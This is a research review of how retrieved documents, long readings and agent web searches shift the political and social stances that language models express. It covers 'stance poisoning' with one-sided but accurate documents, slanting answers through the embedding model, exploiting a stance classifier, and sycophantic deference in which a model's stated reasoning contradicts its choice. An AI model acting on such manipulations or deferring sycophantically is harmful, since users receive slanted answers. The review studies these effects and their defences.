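The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Suppose the model gives a 60% probability, or odds of 1.5 to 1, to the claim that food companies usually report contamination promptly. If the story is three times as likely to turn up when the claim is false, the odds fall to 0.5 to 1 and the probability to 33%.

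On this account, trust in the rival chain should usually fall too, since supermarkets share suppliers, inspectors and commercial pressures. It should rise only if the story contains good news about the rival, such as that inspectors checked every chain and found only one offender. The effect should depend on how reliable the source is, but not on where the story appears in the input.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on disagreements between two sources. In their most closely matched scenarios, they swapped only the sources' track records. GPT-6 Sol always identified the more reliable source and always changed its choice when the records were swapped. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, yet the swap had no net effect on its choices. Presentation order shifted the choices of another model, Qwen3.5-27B, by 44 percentage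 points, but shifted GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.2. The updating account therefore fits some models much better than others.

A model that responds more strongly to evidence does not necessarily respond better. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), the model whose forecasts moved most as evidence arrived also had the worst Brier score, a measure of forecasting error.

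### Continuing the text or inferring a persona

Language models tend to continue a text the way it began. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) studied base models, which have not been trained as assistants. After a sentence such as "The woman gave the book to the man", the models more often completed the next sentence with the same structure. The effect was stronger when the next sentence was about the same person.

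In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a more ambitious version. They argue that a model first learns to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In their view, this training still leaves a range of possible Assistants, and text in the input makes some more likely than others.

If the supermarket story is an indignant exposé, the person most likely to speak next is someone who distrusts big business. That person may also favour higher corporate taxes and stronger unions, so the shift should spread to questions unrelated to the story. The shift should also be smaller when the same facts appear in flat, official prose.

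The shape of a curve alone can't distinguish this account from updating on evidence. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 sample answers in the voice of a particular character, such as a psychopath. They predicted the model's answers by applying Bayes' rule to which character was speaking, and the predictions correlated at 0.98 with held-out results. A good fit to Bayes' rule therefore doesn't show that a model has weighed evidence about supermarkets, since it may be inferring which character is speaking.

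However, the curve can help distinguish the persona account from the survey theory. Bigelow and colleagues found that behaviour changed slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. The survey theory predicts that the first document has the largest effect.

### Deference and resistance

Developers train assistants partly on human ratings, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) identifies this as a source of sycophancy, the tendency to match a user's apparent opinions whether or not they are correct. A model with this tendency might treat a retrieved document as a sign of what the user wants to hear. If its training also taught it to resist pressure or stay neutral on politics, the same document could leave its answer unchanged or push it the other way. This account explains assimilation and contrast without reference to targets and standards.

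A researcher can test whether deference drives the shift by keeping the words the same and changing who presents them. If it does, the supermarket story should influence the model more when an angry user pastes it into the conversation than when a search tool returns it. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) similarly shows a model the same counterargument either as a user's objection or beside its own answer for comparison. Geng and colleagues also distinguish context in which someone tries to persuade the model from context it gathers through reading or research.

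The model's written reasoning may also help distinguish deference from a response to evidence. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) describes what models write when they defer on subjective questions. Some list only the advantages of the favoured option or dismiss its drawbacks, and others argue for one option and then choose the other. One-sided reasoning is weak evidence of deference when the documents are one-sided too, but a conclusion that contradicts the reasoning is harder to explain as a response to evidence.

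Deference may also have limits. In two examples from *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), social pressure changed choices between near-synonyms such as "complicated" and "complex", but not between "complicated" and "intuitive" or "calm" and "hysterical". This suggests that an extreme document would have no effect, whereas the survey theory predicts contrast. The weakness of the deference account is that it can explain any shift toward a document as deference and any shift away as resistance. To test it, researchers must specify in advance which cues should produce each response.

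### Where the predictions differ

The table shows what each account predicts for the supermarket story when a researcher changes one feature of the test. The "shift" is how much less trust in large companies the model expresses after reading the story.

| Change to the test | Inclusion/exclusion | Updating on evidence | Continuation or persona | Deference or resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about an uninvolved rival chain | Trust rises | Trust usually falls, but less | Trust falls | Depends on what the user seems to want |
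| Make the story far more extreme | Larger shift, or a reversal | Larger shift if the story is credible | Larger shift | Little or no shift |
| Include five copies of the story | Little change | No change | Larger shift | Larger shift if the copies look like insistence |
| Put the same facts in flat prose | Little change | No change | Smaller shift | Smaller shift if the original pressed for agreement |
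| Warn that the story may be biased | Smaller shift, or a reversal | Smaller shift, but no reversal | Little change | Depends on who gives the warning |
| Have the user present the story as a personal view | Little change | Smaller shift if the user is a weaker source | Little change | Larger shift, or a reversal |
| Ask about an unrelated political issue | No shift | No shift | Shift in line with the persona | Shift only if the user's view is easy to guess |

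The survey theory's least certain entry is the one for five copies, because a copy adds no new information about the target but may make the story more prominent.

### When a shift is justified

A shift is justified if the added material gives the model relevant information that it lacked, and if the answer moves in the direction and by roughly the amount that the information warrants. Changes in order, repetition and irrelevant text provide no such information and should leave the answer alone. As a formula, whenever contexts A and B contain the same relevant information,

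p(answer | question, A) = p(answer | question, B)

This lets researchers detect an unjustified shift without knowing the right answer. If shuffling five passages changes a model's support for stricter food inspection, at least one of the two answers is wrong by this standard.

Applying the rule takes care. The order of events can matter even when the order of the text should not, because a report that the chain has since replaced its managers may supersede an earlier report. Zhang and colleagues vary these two kinds of order separately. Repetition should count when five newspapers have investigated independently, but not when they all reprint one agency's report.

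It is harder to establish whether the information is new to the model. A researcher could ask the model about the supermarket affair before supplying the story. If the model can already describe the affair in detail, a large shift after it reads the story suggests that the document made familiar facts more prominent, which is the kind of influence survey researchers find in people.

Facts may change a model's answer to a value question without changing its underlying priorities. For example, a story about inspectors missing contamination for a year gives a model that values food safety a reason to support stricter inspection, but no reason to start ranking economic equality above growth.

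Agrawal and colleagues draw a related distinction between factual and opinion questions. More evidence should narrow the range of answers to a factual question, but an answer about what people think should preserve the real spread of their views. Preserving that spread clearly suits "What do shoppers think of supermarkets?" It suits a request for the system's own recommendation less clearly, because the system may have to choose a side.

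To check whether the shift in their experiment was justified, Yao and colleagues had three annotators decide 40 of the requests from the written rules alone. If the strong past cases had only exposed real defects in the new requests, they should have lowered the model's approval mainly on requests the annotators denied. Approval fell by 24.6 points on requests the annotators approved and 23.3 points on those they denied. These estimates are uncertain enough that the true drops could differ considerably, but the model still moved away from the annotators' answers on the requests they approved.

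### True but one-sided evidence

The hardest case is a set of documents that are all accurate and relevant but support only one side. Suppose the search returns five true stories about food companies that hid contamination. If the model treats each one as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of one third, the probability it assigns to the claim that companies usually report contamination promptly falls from 60% to 0.6%.

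The calculation leaves out how the agent found the stories. If the agent searched for "food company cover-ups", it would probably have found five whether cover-ups were common or rare. The likelihood ratio for the whole set is then close to 1, and the probability should stay near 60%. The stories still prove that cover-ups happen. They may also show how companies avoid detection, which could justify changing its view of inspection rules.

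An agent that wrote the query itself has the information it needs to make this correction. A model in a simpler RAG system may see only five numbered passages, with no sign of how the system selected them. Its answer could then be reasonable given its input and still mislead the user. Even a mild retrieval bias toward supporting documents, like the one that Agrawal and colleagues cite, means that about three of every five passages will support the position in the query when the collection is evenly divided.

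It is better to test whether the shift remains after an equally thorough search for the opposite case than to require equal numbers of documents for and against. Requiring equal numbers would create a different distortion, because on some questions the evidence favours one side. For the supermarket question, the agent could also search for companies that reported contamination promptly, and for figures on how often each happens. If the second search returns the model's answer to where it started, the first shift came from the choice of query.

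## Experiments that change the retrieved documents

A researcher can test whether documents shift the values a system expresses by changing only the documents and keeping the question, model and instructions fixed. Yang and colleagues did this in October 2026 with 210 contested questions, five on each of 42 topics, such as whether shops should sell birth control over the counter. They added accurate documents that supported only one side, a method they call stance poisoning. They treat it as an attack because it could sway a chatbot even though a fact-checker would find no false statements in the documents.

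A language model produced the documents by rewriting passages from ProCon, a website that collects arguments on both sides of public controversies. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents and judged that the source passages supported every verifiable claim and that every document clearly took the intended side. This shows that the checked documents were faithful to ProCon, but they could still repeat any errors in the source passages.

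### More documents, larger shifts

Yang and colleagues added two, four, five or seven documents per topic, either all supporting or all opposing. They report the number added as a share of the ProCon documents on the topic, which averaged 6.4% for the smallest addition and 18.9% for the largest. The largest addition was only about 0.6% of the whole collection of about 52,000 documents.

The experiment measured the stance score, which is the average stance of Claude Opus 4.8's answers on a scale from −1 to +1. The score rose from +0.115 to +0.230, +0.297 and +0.373 as the number of supporting documents grew, and fell from −0.129 to −0.197, −0.234 and −0.325 as the number of opposing documents grew.

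The score was +0.043 on the unaltered collection, so the highest dose of supporting documents raised it by 0.33. That is equivalent to about 69 of the 210 answers moving from neutral to supportive, or half as many moving from opposed to supportive. At that dose, an average of only 1.7 of the five passages in the model's input were added ones. The average was 1.4 at the highest dose of opposing documents.

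The evidence is weaker at the lowest dose, two documents per topic. Yang and colleagues found that all eight scores differed from zero, but a better comparison is the score on the unaltered collection, +0.043. Two supporting documents may have had no effect, since the 95% confidence interval (+0.014 to +0.215) includes that score. Two opposing documents probably did have an effect, since their interval (−0.234 to −0.019) excludes it.

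According to the survey theory, each extra document should matter less than the one before. The results for opposing documents fit this, since the first two moved the score by 0.17 and the next five by only 0.20. The results for supporting documents don't, since the first two moved the score by 0.07 and the next five by 0.26. Neither result is a reliable test of the theory, because the dose is the number of documents in the collection, and the retriever determines how many of them reach the model.

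Because only the documents changed, the experiment shows that they caused the shift, and that the shift followed their direction and grew with the dose. It does little to explain why, because the documents concerned the same policy as the question, and nearly every account of context effects predicts assimilation in that case.

### Five models compared

Yang and colleagues repeated the highest dose with four other models. The last column of the table gives the score with supporting documents minus the score with opposing ones. This makes the models easier to compare, because a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" raises or lowers both scores and so largely cancels out.

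| Model | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.698 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 | 0.794 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 | −0.095 | 0.413 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 | −0.353 | 0.788 |
| Llama-4-Maverick-17B | +0.495 | −0.314 | 0.809 |

Gemma shifted only about half as much as most of the others. It also seems to have shifted less in response to opposing documents than to supporting ones, but Yang and colleagues measured the score on the unaltered collection only for Claude. If Gemma's score there was about +0.11, it shifted equally far in both directions. Gemma also had more missing answers. With supporting documents, the score excludes 18 of its 210 answers because the model refused or a content filter blocked them.

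### A quota for each side

Yang and colleagues propose a remedy that works between the retriever and the model. A small classifier labels each of the 20 best-matching documents as supporting, opposing or neutral on the question. The system then passes the model the top two supporting documents, the top two opposing ones and the top neutral one, instead of the top five overall. If it can't fill a category, it searches down to rank 50 and then fills any remaining places by rank.

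They combined this quota with a debiasing prompt, in which they warned the model that the documents might be unbalanced and asked it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side. They also tested the quota and the prompt separately at the two highest doses to measure the effect of each.

| Documents added | Share | No remedy | Prompt only | Quota only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
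| Supporting | 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Opposing | 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| Opposing | 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Most of the reduction in lean came from the quota. The prompt alone had almost no effect on the lean produced by opposing documents, but it removed between 30% and 45% of the lean produced by supporting ones. One explanation is that the prompt's warning makes the model both more neutral and a little less willing to endorse any policy. These effects would add up when the documents support a policy and partly cancel when they oppose it. Adding the prompt to the quota lowered the score in all four rows, which is consistent with this explanation.

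The quota seems to work more by bringing in the other side than by keeping the added documents out. Yang and colleagues compared it with a standard method that picks passages unlike those already chosen. Five passages picked this way can differ in wording and argument but still all take the same side. In the collection with opposing documents, this method passed on slightly fewer of the added documents than the quota did (0.90 per question against 0.99), but the resulting score was −0.148, compared with +0.038 for the quota alone.

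The remedy's weak point is its classifier. For a question about voting machines, two of the added documents supported the machines by attacking online voting. The classifier labelled both as opposing, apparently because of their negative tone, so the model received four supporting passages, one neutral passage and no opposing ones. All four supporting passages were added ones, compared with three without the remedy. The classifier labelled 90.5% of the added documents correctly, but someone who knew how it worked could write documents to exploit this mistake.

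### Whether zero is the right target

Yang and colleagues count the remedy as a success if it moves the score closer to zero. They recognise that a single supportive answer is no problem, and that a score statistically indistinguishable from zero doesn't prove balance. A more basic problem is that the sign of each answer depends on how the question is worded. A system that firmly opposes the death penalty scores +1 on a question about abolishing it and −1 on a question about keeping it. Rewording half the questions could therefore bring the score of a system with strong, consistent views close to zero. Aiming for zero also has the same drawback as requiring equal numbers of documents, since the evidence on some of the 42 topics may favour one side.

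A better target comes from the earlier rule for justified shifts, under which documents that add no new evidence should not change the answer. This experiment is a good test of that because the added documents mostly restate arguments from ProCon passages already in the collection. Someone who read the whole collection would have had little reason to change their position, but the model saw only five passages, so the failure is mainly in the retriever.

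With both parts in place, the remedy also reduced the gap between the two collections from 0.698 to 0.005 for Claude and to less than 0.1 for each of the other four models. These figures are averages, so changes on individual questions could still cancel out.

A system that never took a position would have no gap, so the answers' usefulness also matters. On the unaltered collection, a second model rated how well each answer covered the relevant arguments, and the remedy raised the average rating from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5. Ratings for accuracy and source support barely changed. Two people also compared 50 pairs of answers and, on average, rated those written with the remedy slightly higher.

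### Changing the embedding model

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, also aimed for zero bias, but they changed the embedding model, which determines which documents the system finds. They trained 120 versions of a small embedding model to favour, to varying degrees, documents about women or documents with conservative views. They then combined 40 of these versions with six language models.

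In the political test, the language model received one retrieved document and chose between a liberal and a conservative statement on each of 200 questions, such as how the minimum wage affects workers and businesses. Scores ran from −1 (always liberal) to +1 (always conservative). The documents found by the original embedding model averaged −0.43. Llama 3.1 405B scored −0.81 without documents and −0.47 with them, while Gemma 2 9B went from −0.14 to −0.25. Both models moved toward the documents' average, which made Llama less liberal and Gemma more liberal.

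When Kim and colleagues varied the slant of the documents, the answers changed roughly in a straight line, which they describe as

R = s × E + L + ε

Here R is the slant of the system's answers, E is the slant of the retrieved documents, L is the language model's slant without documents, and ε covers everything else. The sensitivity, s, is the share of a change in the documents' slant that appears in the answers. The published scores imply an s of roughly 1.0 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.5 for Mistral 7B. The slant of Gemma 2 27B, which started close to the political centre, hardly changed.

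The formula seems to give too much weight to the language model's own slant. For Llama 3.1 405B, it predicts a score of about −0.8 with neutral documents unless ε makes up the difference, but the fitted line passes close to zero there. A weighted average comes closer:

R ≈ s × E + (1 − s) × L

For Mistral 7B with the original documents, this formula gives about −0.6, and the observed score was −0.52. The formula has the same form as the earlier illustrative rule for including a document in the picture of the target, with s as the document's weight. On this reading, a document replaces part of the model's own slant instead of adding to it.

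Kim and colleagues usually had to tilt retrieval against the language model's slant to bring the political score to zero. Mistral 7B needed documents with an average slant of +0.53 and Llama 3.1 8B needed +0.40, but +0.04 was enough for Llama 3.1 405B. A developer who switched to a different language model might therefore have to retrain the embedding model. Retrieval quality fell modestly, by at most about 9% on a standard measure.

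It seems odd to give a system mostly conservative sources so that it will choose liberal and conservative statements equally often. A user who checked the citations would get a misleading impression of the debate. The technique would also let an operator slant the answers without changing the language model or editing the documents.

### Stereotypes, with a warning attached

Yang and colleagues' template tells the model to answer only from the documents, so some or all of the shift may come from the model following that instruction. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, gave nearly the opposite instruction. Their prompts describe the retrieved sentences as "social impressions" that may contain biases or stereotypes, and one version also tells the model to focus solely on the actual question.

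They used the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a test in which many questions have no answer in the text. For example, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the question asks which of them was the secretary. The only correct answer is "unknown". The bias score for these ambiguous questions is

100 × (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / all answers

A model that always chose the woman in questions like this one would score 100. Such an answer expresses an assumption about women more than a value, but retrieved text might influence this kind of judgement.

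The researchers built a collection of 64,142 sentences from nine existing datasets. Each stereotype about gender, age, race or religion had an anti-stereotyped counterpart with the groups swapped. For example, the claim that women can't drive was paired with the claim that men can't. The system retrieved ten sentences from the stereotyped set, the anti-stereotyped set or both.

On ambiguous questions about gender, retrieved stereotyped sentences raised the bias scores of all 16 models, and for ten of them the 95% intervals with and without retrieval didn't overlap. The score of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-72B rose from −0.5 to 12.2, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini from 2.1 to 9.7. Anti-stereotyped sentences lowered the scores of 13 models and slightly raised those of the other three. Obedience doesn't explain these shifts well, because the prompts gave the models reason to distrust the sentences.

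Zhang and colleagues call the increase amplification, which could wrongly suggest that the answers were more stereotyped than the documents. The increase is relative to the models' scores without documents. Every sentence in the stereotyped set expressed a stereotype, yet no model scored above 40 on gender. On average, the documents had much less effect when the text answered the question, for instance by saying that the man took the notes.

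Two of the models, both instruction-tuned, also answered with different mixtures of the two sets:

| Stereotyped share of the collection | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 10.0 | −2.4 |
| 0% | 10.2 | −8.4 |
| 25% | 11.5 | −5.3 |
| 50% | 15.4 | −3.1 |
| 75% | 20.7 | 2.6 |
| 100% | 24.0 | 4.6 |

Both scores rise steadily with the share of stereotypes, as in the stance experiment. An even mixture brought the larger model close to the score it gets without documents, but left the smaller one more than five points above its own. Sentences about gender may encourage the smaller model to guess from gender when it should answer "unknown", whether they support a stereotype or contradict it. If so, a quota that balances the two kinds of sentence wouldn't prevent the guessing.

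Some of the effect spread to groups that the collection didn't deliberately cover. With the stereotyped set, Qwen2.5-7B's score on questions about physical appearance rose from 10.8 to 23.5, and GPT-3.5's score on questions about nationality rose from 17.8 to 24.1. This resembles what the persona account predicts, since a character who believes one stereotype probably believes others. But the evidence is limited, because about two thirds of the sentences retrieved for nationality questions concerned race, a closely related subject. Qwen2.5-7B's score on questions about sexual orientation didn't change.

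The researchers repeated the test in Chinese and Japanese with machine-translated sentences and averaged the scores of five models. For Chinese questions about gender, stereotyped sentences raised the average from 9.0 to 31.8, and anti-stereotyped ones lowered it to −8.3. The Japanese results were less consistent. Stereotyped sentences raised the gender score from 1.5 to 11.2 but left the age score at about 24. Translation may partly explain this, since 16% of the Japanese sentences in a sample had lost their gender pronouns, compared with 2% of the Chinese ones.

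### Remedies for stereotyped answers

Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the bias through prompting and further training. Prompting gave inconsistent results. When GPT-3.5 was given stereotyped sentences, adding four worked examples of unbiased answers raised its bias score from 14.5 to 25.2. Another method has the model answer first with the social groups replaced by placeholders, then answer the original question with an instruction to ignore stereotypes. This method cut GPT-3.5's score to zero but raised that of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B from 4.6 to 16.8.

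Zhang and colleagues trained the models with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training on about 8,000 dialogues about gender lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B with stereotyped sentences only from 24.0 to 21.7, and that of Llama 3 8B from 14.7 to 10.1. Zhang and colleagues consider this the more robust remedy. But training also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score without documents, from 10.0 to 6.3. The stereotyped sentences therefore added 14.0 points before training and 15.4 after it, so training did not make this model less susceptible to the documents, even though it lowered its score without them.

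A simpler method did at least as well. GPT-3.5 first condensed the retrieved sentences into a short, neutral summary, and the models answered from that. This lowered the scores of all four models tested, with Qwen2.5-7B's falling to 18.3. Like the quota, this method changes the text the model reads rather than instructing the model to resist that text's influence.

### What instructions can do by themselves

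*Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis* (Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues, 2026) used academic articles about COVID-19. Some promoted treatments that health agencies had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine, while others followed accepted medical standards. Lexical multidimensional analysis finds pairs of words that tend to occur in the same articles, and a linguist then interprets each group of pairs as a way of talking about the subject. The researchers chose 30 articles that best represented six of these ways of talking about COVID-19.

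Four models answered questions with and without passages from the articles, and the researchers measured how closely the answers resembled the articles, on a scale where 1 means identical. With the passages, average similarity rose from 0.80 to 0.87 for articles favouring hydroxychloroquine and stayed at 0.78 for articles that emphasised research ethics.

These figures are weak evidence that the models' values changed. When the models were given passages, the standard prompt included an instruction to use only those passages, so the models may again have been following instructions. An answer can also resemble the articles without agreeing with them, since one that describes the hydroxychloroquine trials in order to reject them will share much of the articles' vocabulary.

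An example from the same paper illustrates both problems. Asked about hydroxychloroquine combined with an antibiotic, without any passages, Gemini 2.0 explained that rigorous trials had found no benefit. When the prompt described one of the positions and told the model to reflect it, again without passages, Gemini called the combination a potentially effective treatment, so an instruction alone was enough to reverse the answer. Yet Gemini's overall similarity to the articles favouring hydroxychloroquine was lower under this kind of prompt (0.75) than under the standard one (0.81). One example can't represent the average, but similarity is a poor guide to stance if it can fall while an answer changes to endorsement.

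The follow-up study *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (Salari, Amamou and colleagues, 2026) varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Similarity was usually lowest at 0.1, the least random setting. With retrieval and a standard prompt, similarity rose gradually up to a temperature of 0.9, and when the prompt also described the position, it peaked at 0.5. These changes were small, and the type of prompt explained far more of the variation than temperature did. Answers with retrieved passages were about 70% longer than answers without them, at least under the prompt that described the position, and length alone may increase some kinds of similarity.

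In the follow-up, the researchers tested obedience more directly by showing GPT-4o-mini the same kind of material but telling it to remain strictly neutral. Its answers became less similar to the articles, so at least part of the similarity depends on the instructions in the prompt.

To separate obedience from other kinds of influence, an experiment would have to vary the instructions and the documents independently. Researchers could tell the model to answer only from the documents in half the trials, and ask for its own recommendation with the documents as background in the other half. Within each half, the documents would support one side in some trials and the opposite side in others. If the model's own recommendations did not change with the side the documents supported, but its answers from the documents did, obedience would explain the shift. None of these experiments does this with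 political questions. The distinction may matter less to users, because a product whose developer has told it to answer from the documents will give slanted answers whether or not obedience is the cause.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine what the documents change inside a model. Before a model writes its first word, it turns the whole input into a series of vectors, the last of which determines the probabilities for the next token. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) compared these vectors with and without documents in three models. They used factual questions, so the results apply to value questions only by analogy.

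A relevant document hardly moved the final vector, while a document retrieved for some other question moved it a long way. The large movement reflected a refusal to answer. Gemma 3 27B refused 98% of the time when it received a random document, even on trivia questions it could answer correctly without any document. The version without assistant training still answered 89% of the same questions correctly, so the refusals came mostly from that training.

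A document can change a model's answer even when it causes only a small internal movement. Yeh and Li also looked at questions that Gemma had answered wrongly without documents. With a relevant document, it answered 65% of them correctly, although the final vector again stayed close to where it had been. A one-sided document about a policy could probably also change a model's answer without showing up clearly in this kind of measurement.

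The refusals also complicate the choice of a control condition. If a researcher compares five political passages with five irrelevant ones of the same length, the irrelevant passages could make the model decline to answer, and the stance score leaves refusals out. Neutral passages on the same topic would be a safer control, since Yeh and Li found that a single relevant document among three random ones restored most of the correct answers.

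## Experiments with agents that read, search and act

In the retrieval experiments, researchers supplied the documents and the model answered straight away. An agent may read a whole book first, choose its own sources or work on a task for hours, and anything that builds up in its context could affect its next answer. In November 2025, Geng and colleagues published tests of reading and web research. They asked six models the same 51 political questions before and after each task.

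In the reading task, the model received the text of one of 14 political works, cut off at 80,000 words, and was asked to summarise the parts that captured the work's spirit. Half of the works lean conservative, such as Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, and half lean progressive, such as Karl Marx's *Capital*. In the research task, the agent received only a title and had to find material about the work on the web, copy it into its context and summarise it. Neither task involved anyone trying to persuade the model.

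The table shows the percentage of answers that changed, and the percentage of actions that changed in tasks with tools, such as the border checkpoint task described earlier.

| Model | Answers after reading | Answers after research | Actions after reading | Actions after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
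| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |

### What reading did to the answers

These percentages count changes in either direction, so they overstate how far the models moved toward what they had read. After reading conservative works, GPT-5 changed about 15% of its answers on average, but its net shift toward conservative positions was only 7.2 percentage points. Roughly 11% of its answers must have moved toward the text and 4% away from it.

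Some of the changes may also be due to chance. Geng and colleagues report no runs in which a model answered the questions twice with nothing, or only meaningless filler, in between. The research results are a rough substitute. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers after research, so random variation probably explains little of the 13.5% it changed after reading. (Averaging its published results for the 14 works gives 10.4%, which is still far higher than 1.7%.) Grok changed 10.8% after research, so chance could explain more of its changes.

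Conservative works had a larger effect than progressive ones, mainly because the models started out leaning progressive. GPT-5 initially took the conservative side on 11 of the 51 topics, so a conservative book could change up to 40 of its answers, while a progressive book could change only 11. GPT-5's net shift after progressive works was 1.4 points. As a share of the answers each type of book could change, the two shifts are much closer, at about 9% for conservative works and between 6% and 7% for progressive ones.

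Ratings from 0 to 100 show the same imbalance. On average, Kirk's book moved Grok's ratings 54.7 points away from the side they started on, Claude's 27.8 and GPT-5's 10.2. No model's average was above 5 for progressive works. But a progressive book that made progressive answers firmer would lower this average.

Individual works also differed widely in their effect. Niccolò Machiavelli's *The Prince*, which contains little about modern policy, moved Grok's ratings by 10.4 points. *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a programme for government with positions on many of the survey topics, moved them by 56.3. We would expect this if the models were responding to relevant arguments, although Kirk's history of conservative thought had almost as large an effect.

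To test the effect of length, Geng and colleagues gave four of the models 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of two conservative and two progressive works. Longer conservative texts generally produced larger shifts, while progressive texts usually produced a shift early or not at all. This difference may again arise because a model that starts with few conservative answers soon runs out of answers to change. Geng and colleagues chose works that had already produced visible changes, so these four works are a poor guide to how length matters in general.

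### Removing the relevant sentences

If a model's answers shift because of the evidence it reads, sentences about gun control should change its answer on gun control the most. To test this, Geng and colleagues used an embedding model to find the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic. They replaced the closest 10, 50, 100 or 200 with a redaction marker and had Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 read the rest. In a second version, the models read only the closest sentences.

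Masking those sentences did not reliably remove the shift. Grok changed 90.0% of its answers with the conservative works intact, and 86.7%, 83.3%, 90.0% and 90.0% with 10, 50, 100 and 200 sentences masked, respectively. DeepSeek's shift after conservative works fell from 16.7% to 6.7% with 200 sentences masked, but the test used only three conservative works and ten topics, so this is a drop from five changed answers to two. After progressive works, masking 200 sentences raised the share of answers DeepSeek changed from 10.0% to 27.8%.

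Geng and colleagues conclude that the shift comes more from the broad framing of the whole text than from specific information about a topic. This counts against the simplest version of the updating account. So does the fame of the books, since the models had probably seen most of them in training and little in them would have been new. The persona account fits better. After 80,000 words of Kirk, a model may keep answering as someone with his outlook would, whether or not he mentions the topic.

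The test is weaker than it looks, though, because similarity of meaning is a poor measure of relevance. Edmund Burke's warnings about tearing down old institutions bear on whether to abolish the Electoral College, but they share few words with that question. The test also masked little of the text. At 20 words to a sentence, 80,000 words contain about 4,000 sentences, so masking 200 of them hides only 5%.

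In the second version of the test, ten closely related sentences from conservative works led Grok to change 76.7% of its answers, and 50 sentences brought the figure back to 90.0%. The relevant sentences were enough to produce most of the shift, even though Grok could also shift without them. One explanation is that a long political book repeats its argument many times, so the remaining 95% still contains plenty of evidence.

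The ten topics must also have been unusually easy to move, because across all 51 topics Grok changed only about 34% of its answers after reading conservative works, compared with 90% in this test. A cleaner experiment would give the model nonpolitical writing by one of the same authors. Roger Scruton, whose *Conservatism* is one of the 14 works, also wrote a book about wine. If reading Scruton on wine made a model more conservative on immigration, the change would be hard to explain with the updating account.

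### When the agent chooses what to read

All six models changed fewer of their answers after research than after reading. Geng and colleagues think this is because the research agents, constrained by providers' copyright rules, often collected short excerpts and summaries instead of full texts. The kind of text may also matter, since a web page about *Capital* is more likely to describe or criticise Marx's argument than to make it at length. Having the models read a book-length collection of reviews would help to separate the effect of length from the effect of the kind of text.

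When an agent does research, early results affect what it looks for next, which adds another source of variation. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, using a public agent called Open Deep Research and 36 contested claims. For each claim, they gave the agent a fixed pool of documents and changed only the ranking, putting either the supporting or the opposing documents first. They scored each document from −1 (fully opposing) to +1 (fully supporting) and averaged the scores of the documents the agent read.

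After two documents, the averages under the two rankings differed by 0.58, more than a quarter of the scale. Both searches in each pair began with the same query, but by the fourth round the queries differed in 64% of pairs, so the ranking had affected the agent's later queries as well as its first results. Xiao and colleagues measured the evidence the agent read, not the position it took, so their result doesn't show whether the ranking changed its answers. The retrieval experiments suggest that the answers would often have followed the evidence.

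They also propose a correction that estimates what the whole pool supports from the few documents an agent opened. It predicts the direction of every document in advance, then adjusts for how likely the agent was to select each one it read. This cut the difference between rankings from 0.58 to 0.07. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the predictions, which alone missed the pool's true average by 0.240, compared with 0.229 after the adjustment and 0.573 for a plain average of the documents read. The method also needs a complete list of the candidate documents, which nobody has for the open web.

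Ranking seems to matter less when a page makes a false factual claim. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents, including Gemini Deep Research, with misleading pages and counted the reports that endorsed the false conclusion. A page's rank and additional misleading pages after the first had limited influence. The source's apparent authority and presentation style had more influence. A system that updates on evidence should take authority into account, but relying on presentation style is harder to justify. The results may differ for value questions, since shifts were larger with more documents in the stance experiment with ProCon passages.

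Even an agent with good sources has to decide what counts as a good outcome. In November 2026, Sharma and Suchdev had two agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses (*How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, 2026). Some prompts asked for special attention to long-term growth without saying how to judge it. When the resulting reports ranked the companies, the agent built on GPT-5.6 Terra weighed growth against risk or predictability and favoured Microsoft, while the agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 looked at how fast each company was growing and favoured Alphabet.

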